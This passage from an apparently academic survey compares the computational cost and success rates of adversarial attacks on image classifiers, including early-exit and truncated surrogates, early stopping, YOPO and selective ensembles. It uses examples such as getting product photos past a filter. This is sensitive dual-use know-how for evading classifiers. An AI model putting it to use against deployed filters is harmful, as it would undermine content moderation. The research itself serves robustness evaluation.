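Recent research has focused more on how the surrogate and target were trained. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 attacks against defended ImageNet networks, with perturbations bounded by 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded 87.39% of the time on an undefended network and 2.17% of the time on one with a 2020 adversarial training defence. Using adversarially trained surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets.

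*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, reports that adversarial examples can transfer poorly between two networks with the same architecture if only one of them has had adversarial training. Examples made on an ordinary early-exit surrogate are therefore likely to do badly against an adversarially trained target, whichever exit the attacker uses. The surrogate would need adversarial training too, which can make its shallow exits much harder to attack.

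The 2026 paper also offers a way to separate good surrogates from easy targets. It divides the transfer success rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target. Suppose that transfer succeeds 55% of the time from an early-exit network to a static one, and 40% in the other direction. If white-box attacks succeed on 95% of images for the static target and 60% for the early-exit target, the adjusted rates are

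$$\frac{55}{95} \approx 0.58, \qquad \frac{40}{60} \approx 0.67$$

and the order reverses. Haque and Yang could have made this adjustment without training any new networks, although it would not have corrected for differences in architecture between the surrogates.

None of this recent work appears to test early-exit surrogates directly. The adversarially trained classifiers in the 2026 paper are a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and two vision transformers, and Klause and Bunzel compared standard convolutional networks. A first test could be small, because Demontis and colleagues found that gradient alignment correlates with transfer and can be measured without running an attack. For each test image, an experimenter would compute one gradient at every exit of the surrogate and one on each of several targets, then measure the angles between the surrogate's gradients and the targets'. If alignment peaked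 at a middle exit and fell off towards the first, as the results of Inkawhich and colleagues suggest, an attacker would have to give up some of the computational saving to get examples that transfer.

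## Cost and success compared with attacks on static networks

An attack through an early exit can be a better choice than an attack through a whole static network, even if it fails more often, provided it saves enough computation. The fourth premise of Haque and Yang's argument is about the alternatives to early exits, because the saving is no reason to use them if an attacker can save as much on a static network.

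### Cost per successful example

Suppose each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. The attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average for one success, so a successful example costs $c/p$. If the early-exit attack costs a fraction $f$ of the static one, it does better when

$$\frac{f\,c_S}{p_E} < \frac{c_S}{p_S}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p_E > f\,p_S$$

In the worked example of a network with exits at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its depth, 20 steps of PGD took 3,200 million operations on the static network and 1,600 million on the early-exit one, so $f = 0.5$. With invented success rates, the costs per success are:

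| Attack | Operations per attempt (millions) | Success rate | Operations per success (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 3,200 | 60% | 5,333 |
| Early-exit | 1,600 | 35% | 4,571 |
| Early-exit | 1,600 | 30% | 5,333 |
| Early-exit | 1,600 | 25% | 6,400 |

The early-exit attack can afford to lose almost half of its successes, but no more than that.

The rule leads to different choices for different targets in published results. On Hu and colleagues' undefended ResNet, attacks on exit 1 and on the final exit both worked on nearly every image, so each success at exit 1 took about a sixteenth of the computation, but the target was the early-exit network itself. In the adversarially trained baseline from *NEO-KD*, attacks on exit 1 fooled the final exit on 12.89% of images, compared with 80.03% for attacks on the final exit. Exit 1 is the better choice in that case only if it takes less than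 $12.89/80.03 \approx 16\%$ of the full computation. The limit for exit 4 is 29%, and the fourth of seven exits may well take more than that.

### When the attacker can't choose the image

Cost per success is a suitable measure for an attacker who has many interchangeable images, such as a seller who wants to get any of 10,000 product photographs past a filter. When one image fails, the seller moves on to the next.

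Computation per success is a misleading measure if a particular image has to fool the target. At the rates above, the static attack fools 600 of 1,000 images and the early-exit attack fools 350, and using less computation per success doesn't make up for fooling 250 fewer images. Repeating the early-exit attack on the images it missed may not help much, since Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached very similar losses from different random starting points. The measure is also misleading for researchers who measure robust accuracy, because they need the strongest attack on every image.

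An attacker could try the early exit first and run the static attack only on the failures. Suppose the static attack would also have fooled every image that the early-exit attack fools. The combination then costs

$$1{,}600 + 0.65 \times 3{,}200 = 3{,}680$$

million operations per image, which is more than the static attack alone, for the same 600 successes. In general, this saves computation only if $p_E > f$. The early-exit attack would have to succeed on more than 50% of images, not 30%. The combination is more attractive if the two attacks fool different images, because it then also raises the number of successes.

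The attacker also has to submit each example to someone else's network to find out whether it works, and each submission may cost money or attract attention. The static attack, with a 60% success rate, needs an average of 1.7 submissions per success, while the early-exit attack, at 35%, needs 2.9. If each submission is counted as 3,200 million operations, the static attack needs fewer operations per success, at 10,667 million compared with 13,714 million for the early-exit attack.

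The target's training can matter more than all of this. Making an example takes the same computation whatever the target. When Djilani and colleagues tested LGV on an adversarially trained network, its success rate dropped so far that each success took about 40 times as much computation. Halving the computation per step offsets very little of that increase. A better-matched surrogate can offset more. BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates with feedback from the target, raised its success rate on the most robust networks from 1.26% to 12.55% when it used recent adversarially trained surrogates.

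### Adding the cost of training

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of attacks on networks that process graphs, separates the cost of an attack into training the surrogate, preparing the attack and running it. An image attacker can include training by spreading its cost $T$ over the $N$ examples they attempt:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c + T/N}{p}$$

Training the static surrogate takes about $1.32 \times 10^{15}$ operations, based on the 5.5 million training runs estimated earlier for Haque and Yang's setup and 240 million operations per run (three forward passes of the example network). Joint training with exits adds roughly 10%.

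If attacks succeed 60% of the time on static networks and 35% on early-exit networks, the early-exit attack uses less compute per success, including training, only after about 2.6 million attempts. With equal success rates, it would take about 82,500. The difference is so large because a less successful attack spreads all of the training compute over fewer successes, while at equal rates the early-exit attack only has to make up for the extra 10% used to train the exits.

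An attacker who downloads a surrogate doesn't have to train one, and trained static networks are easy to find. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 20 of them from PyTorch libraries for *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*. Downloading can't always replace training, though, because some surrogates, such as Haque and Yang's, learn from the labels of the particular target.

### How researchers measure attack cost

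Papers on new attacks have often compared attacks at equal numbers of steps, although some attacks run the network several times per step. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) instead compares them by forward and backward passes. Its software wraps the network to count these passes and stops each attack after 2,000 in total, the equivalent of 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. The paper tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks this way.

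Running times can differ a lot for the same number of passes. On CIFAR-10, PGD from the AdvLib library and repeated FGSM from the Foolbox library each used about 1,990 passes, but PGD took 282 seconds and FGSM took 692. The benchmark searches for the smallest bound at which each attack works, and only AdvLib can test a different bound for each image at once, which could explain the gap.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use the same unit and build combinations of attacks for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. Under the per-pixel bound, raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 passes lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on 13 networks that they had not used to design the combinations. Many attacks on static networks could presumably save computation by stopping sooner.

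The computation used by early-exit attacks needs to be measured in operations rather than forward passes, because the passes differ in length. Some recent work on language models already counts operations. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures an attack by its cumulative floating-point operations, which do not depend on the GPU or the batch size. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox, records operations, running time and the number of forward passes separately. An early-exit comparison would need both operations and running time, because batching can prevent a reduction in operations from saving any time.

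The examples also have to be of comparable quality, because an attack that is allowed to damage the image more can easily look more efficient. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports time per image on two kinds of GPU, excluding the time to load the models. Only two of the attacks it compares were faster than its own basic version, and they scored 94.0 and 77.2 on FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better.

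### Small and truncated static surrogates

The simplest way to reduce the cost of a step is to use a smaller network. Bu timed 50 steps of PGD on 16 ImageNet-sized images with ResNets of different depths. The last column applies the break-even rule, with ResNet-50 as the standard:

| Surrogate | Time (seconds) | Success rate needed, relative to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.13 | 0.31 |
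| ResNet-34 | 3.57 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.89 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-101 | 11.92 | 1.73 |
| ResNet-152 | 16.49 | 2.39 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-18 reduces the running time by 69%. This was measured on a GPU with all the images still in one batch, whereas the 50% saving in the early-exit example was calculated by counting operations.

Smaller surrogates can be at least as successful as larger ones. Wu and colleagues found that attacks made with smaller surrogates usually transferred better. Yang and colleagues compared groups of four surrogates from the same family, using MI-FGSM on 1,000 images and averaging over eight targets. Four ResNets succeeded 73.3% of the time and took 1.8 minutes. Four dual path networks, a heavier design, succeeded 73.0% of the time but took 6.4 minutes, or 3.6 times as long per success, and needed three times as much GPU memory.

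These networks differ from an early exit in more than size. A truncated network is a closer match. An attacker makes one by cutting a static network off part-way and adding a classifier there. If the original weights stay frozen and the classifier is the same, the truncated network computes the same function as an early-exit network up to that exit, so the gradients and adversarial examples are identical. Attacking a fixed exit of a frozen network therefore has no advantage over attacking a truncated static network.

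Joint training could make a difference because the later exits also influence the early layers, and might lead them to learn features that deeper networks use, which would help transfer. A truncated network trained on its own lacks this influence, but at half the depth it takes about half as much computation to train as the full static network, while the jointly trained early-exit network takes 10% more than the full static network. Haque and Yang did not include truncated surrogates, so their results can't show whether joint training is worth the extra computation. The nearest evidence comes from Inkawhich and colleagues, who got good transfer from classifiers on the middle layers of frozen static networks.

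### Stopping when the label changes

PGD often runs for a fixed number of steps, even if the network already misclassifies the image after three. The attacker can instead check the prediction at every step and stop at the first error. On a static network, this check adds almost no computation because the forward pass for the next gradient already produces the prediction.

Suppose the static attack succeeds on 60% of images, after six steps on average, and runs all 20 steps on the others. The average attempt then takes

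$$0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 20 = 11.6$$

steps, or 1,856 million operations. The cost per success falls from 5,333 to 3,093 million, well below the 4,571 million of the early-exit attack that runs all its steps.

The early-exit attacker can stop early too, but if the example must fool the final exit, checking for success requires running the rest of the forward pass. This raises the average step from 80 million operations to 120 million. With a 35% success rate, and still six steps for each success, an attempt takes an average of 15.1 steps and 1,812 million operations. That is 5,177 million operations per success, much more than the static attack. When successful attacks stop early, failed attempts use most of the computation, so a low success rate is a greater disadvantage than before. If the target is the early-exit network itself, the check requires no extra computation because the network's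 answer comes from the exit where the image stops.

The amount of computation AutoAttack needs suggests how large the saving can be. AutoAttack applies four attacks in sequence, and Scionis and colleagues counted its passes on different networks and with different kinds of bound. It needed 183 passes on a network with no robust accuracy, about 3,600 at 35.5% robust accuracy, and 7,566 at 77.1%. The number of passes rises almost linearly, by about 96 per percentage point, as expected if AutoAttack drops each image once an attack succeeds.

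Stopping early can also mean giving up on better examples. Cinà and colleagues attribute the speed of VFGA, an attack that tries to change as few pixel values as possible, to its early stopping. They compared it with $\sigma$-zero, the strongest attack of the same kind, and put no limit on the number of changed values when they counted successes:

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Time (seconds) |
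|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VFGA | 94.4% | 106.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\sigma$-zero | 100% | 292.2 |
| ImageNet | VFGA | 63.6% | 76.4 |
| ImageNet | $\sigma$-zero | 100% | 345.2 |

VFGA took less than 40% as long per successful attack on both datasets. But it failed on more than a third of the ImageNet images, and Cinà and colleagues consider it less reliable on that dataset. It also needed larger changes than $\sigma$-zero.

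For a transfer attack, stopping at the first error on the surrogate is riskier because the image has only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary may lie further away. An attacker could continue until the surrogate is wrong by a larger margin, but this would use some of the computation saved by stopping early.

### Reusing the gradient of the upper layers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, designed a method called YOPO to make adversarial training faster. It uses the fact that an attack on the image acts on the rest of the network only through the first layer. Let $h$ be the first layer's output and $v = \partial J / \partial h$ the gradient of the loss at that point. The input gradient is

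$$\nabla_x J = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} v$$

PGD recomputes both parts at every step. YOPO computes $v$ with one full forward and backward pass, then keeps it fixed for several updates. For each update it recomputes only the first layer's part, and after the last one it computes a new $v$. YOPO-5-3 computes $v$ five times and makes three updates with each, for 15 updates in total.

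An attack on the example network that makes 20 updates in five groups of four would need five full steps, which take 800 million operations. If the first layer accounts for 1% of the computation, the other 15 updates add 24 million. The attack would then use 74% fewer operations, so by the break-even rule it would need a success rate of about 15% to match a static PGD attack that succeeds 60% of the time.

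Some of this saving may be available without YOPO. If the first layer is a convolution with no activation function, its derivative is the same for every image. All four updates in a group then go in the same direction, and together they equal one step four times as long. Five PGD steps of that length would produce the same example.

The published results concern training. On CIFAR-10, YOPO-5-3 trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet in 476 minutes, while ten-step PGD took 2,713. Robust accuracy against a 20-step attack was 47.98% with YOPO and 47.04% with PGD. Reusing gradients cut the time per epoch by a little over half, from about 25.8 minutes to 11.9. The rest of the nearly sixfold difference came from training for 40 epochs instead of 105. The accuracy figures show that YOPO's examples were good enough to train on, but not how often they would fool a separate target.

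### Using different surrogates at each step

Attackers often improve transfer by using several surrogates, which multiplies the computation needed for each step. The selective ensemble attack of Yang and colleagues instead draws a random subset of the surrogates at each step, averages their scores, and follows the gradient of the resulting loss. Over the full attack, it still uses most or all of the surrogates on every image.

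They tested this with ten steps of MI-FGSM and a bound of 16/255, again on 1,000 images and eight targets. The last column divides the total time by the average number of successes per target:

| Surrogates used at each step | Average success rate | Total time (minutes) | Time per success (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 45.2% | 5.4 | 0.72 |
| The same three of four | 40.6% | 4.5 | 0.67 |
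| A random three of four | 45.2% | 4.6 | 0.61 |
| A random two of four | 44.4% | 3.1 | 0.42 |

Changing the subset of surrogates made up for the missing one and added almost no time. Using two surrogates at a time reduced the time per success by 42% and lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. The drop was larger with some other attack methods. With DI, which randomly resizes and pads the image, using two of four surrogates lowered the success rate from 64.8% to 58.7%.

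The method helps more when there are many surrogates to choose from. Attacks using four surrogates chosen at random from 20 succeeded 88.4% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a fixed four and 93.2% for all 20. Using all 20 takes five times as much computation per step as using four. The reported times assume that all the surrogates stay in GPU memory. When Yang and colleagues included reloading time, two random surrogates out of 20 still did better than a fixed four, succeeding 82.4% of the time in 5.3 minutes, compared with 72.7% in 5.4 minutes.

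An attacker could try the same idea on an early-exit network by choosing one exit at random for each step. On the network with exits at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its layers, each step would run 62.5% of them on average. But the exits share most of their layers, so their gradients are probably more alike than those of separate networks, and the gain in transfer could be much smaller.

### Savings and evidence side by side

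Most of these shortcuts also work on early-exit networks, so a fair test would give both attackers the same ones, including semi-backward propagation. The savings in the table are measured against different baselines, so they should not be ranked.

| Method | Saving | Evidence on success | Comparison with an early-exit attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-exit surrogate | 50% of operations in the invented example; no measured cost per attack found | Haque and Yang measured transfer, but not against the same targets as static surrogates | – |
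| Smaller static surrogates | 69% of the time for ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-50; 72% for four ResNets instead of four dual path networks | 73.3% for the ResNets, 73.0% for the dual path networks | No measurement found |
| Truncated static surrogate | The same per step as a fixed exit at that depth, with less training | No direct measurement found; identical to a fixed exit if the weights are frozen | No measurement found for joint training |
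| Stopping at success | 64% of the time for VFGA instead of $\sigma$-zero on CIFAR-10 | 94.4% for VFGA, 100% for $\sigma$-zero; 63.6% and 100% on ImageNet | No measurement found |
| YOPO | About 54% of training time per epoch | Similar robustness after training; no attack success rate found | No measurement found |
| Selective ensemble attack | 15% of the time with three of four surrogates, 43% with two | 45.2% and 44.4%, compared with 45.2% for all four | No measurement found |
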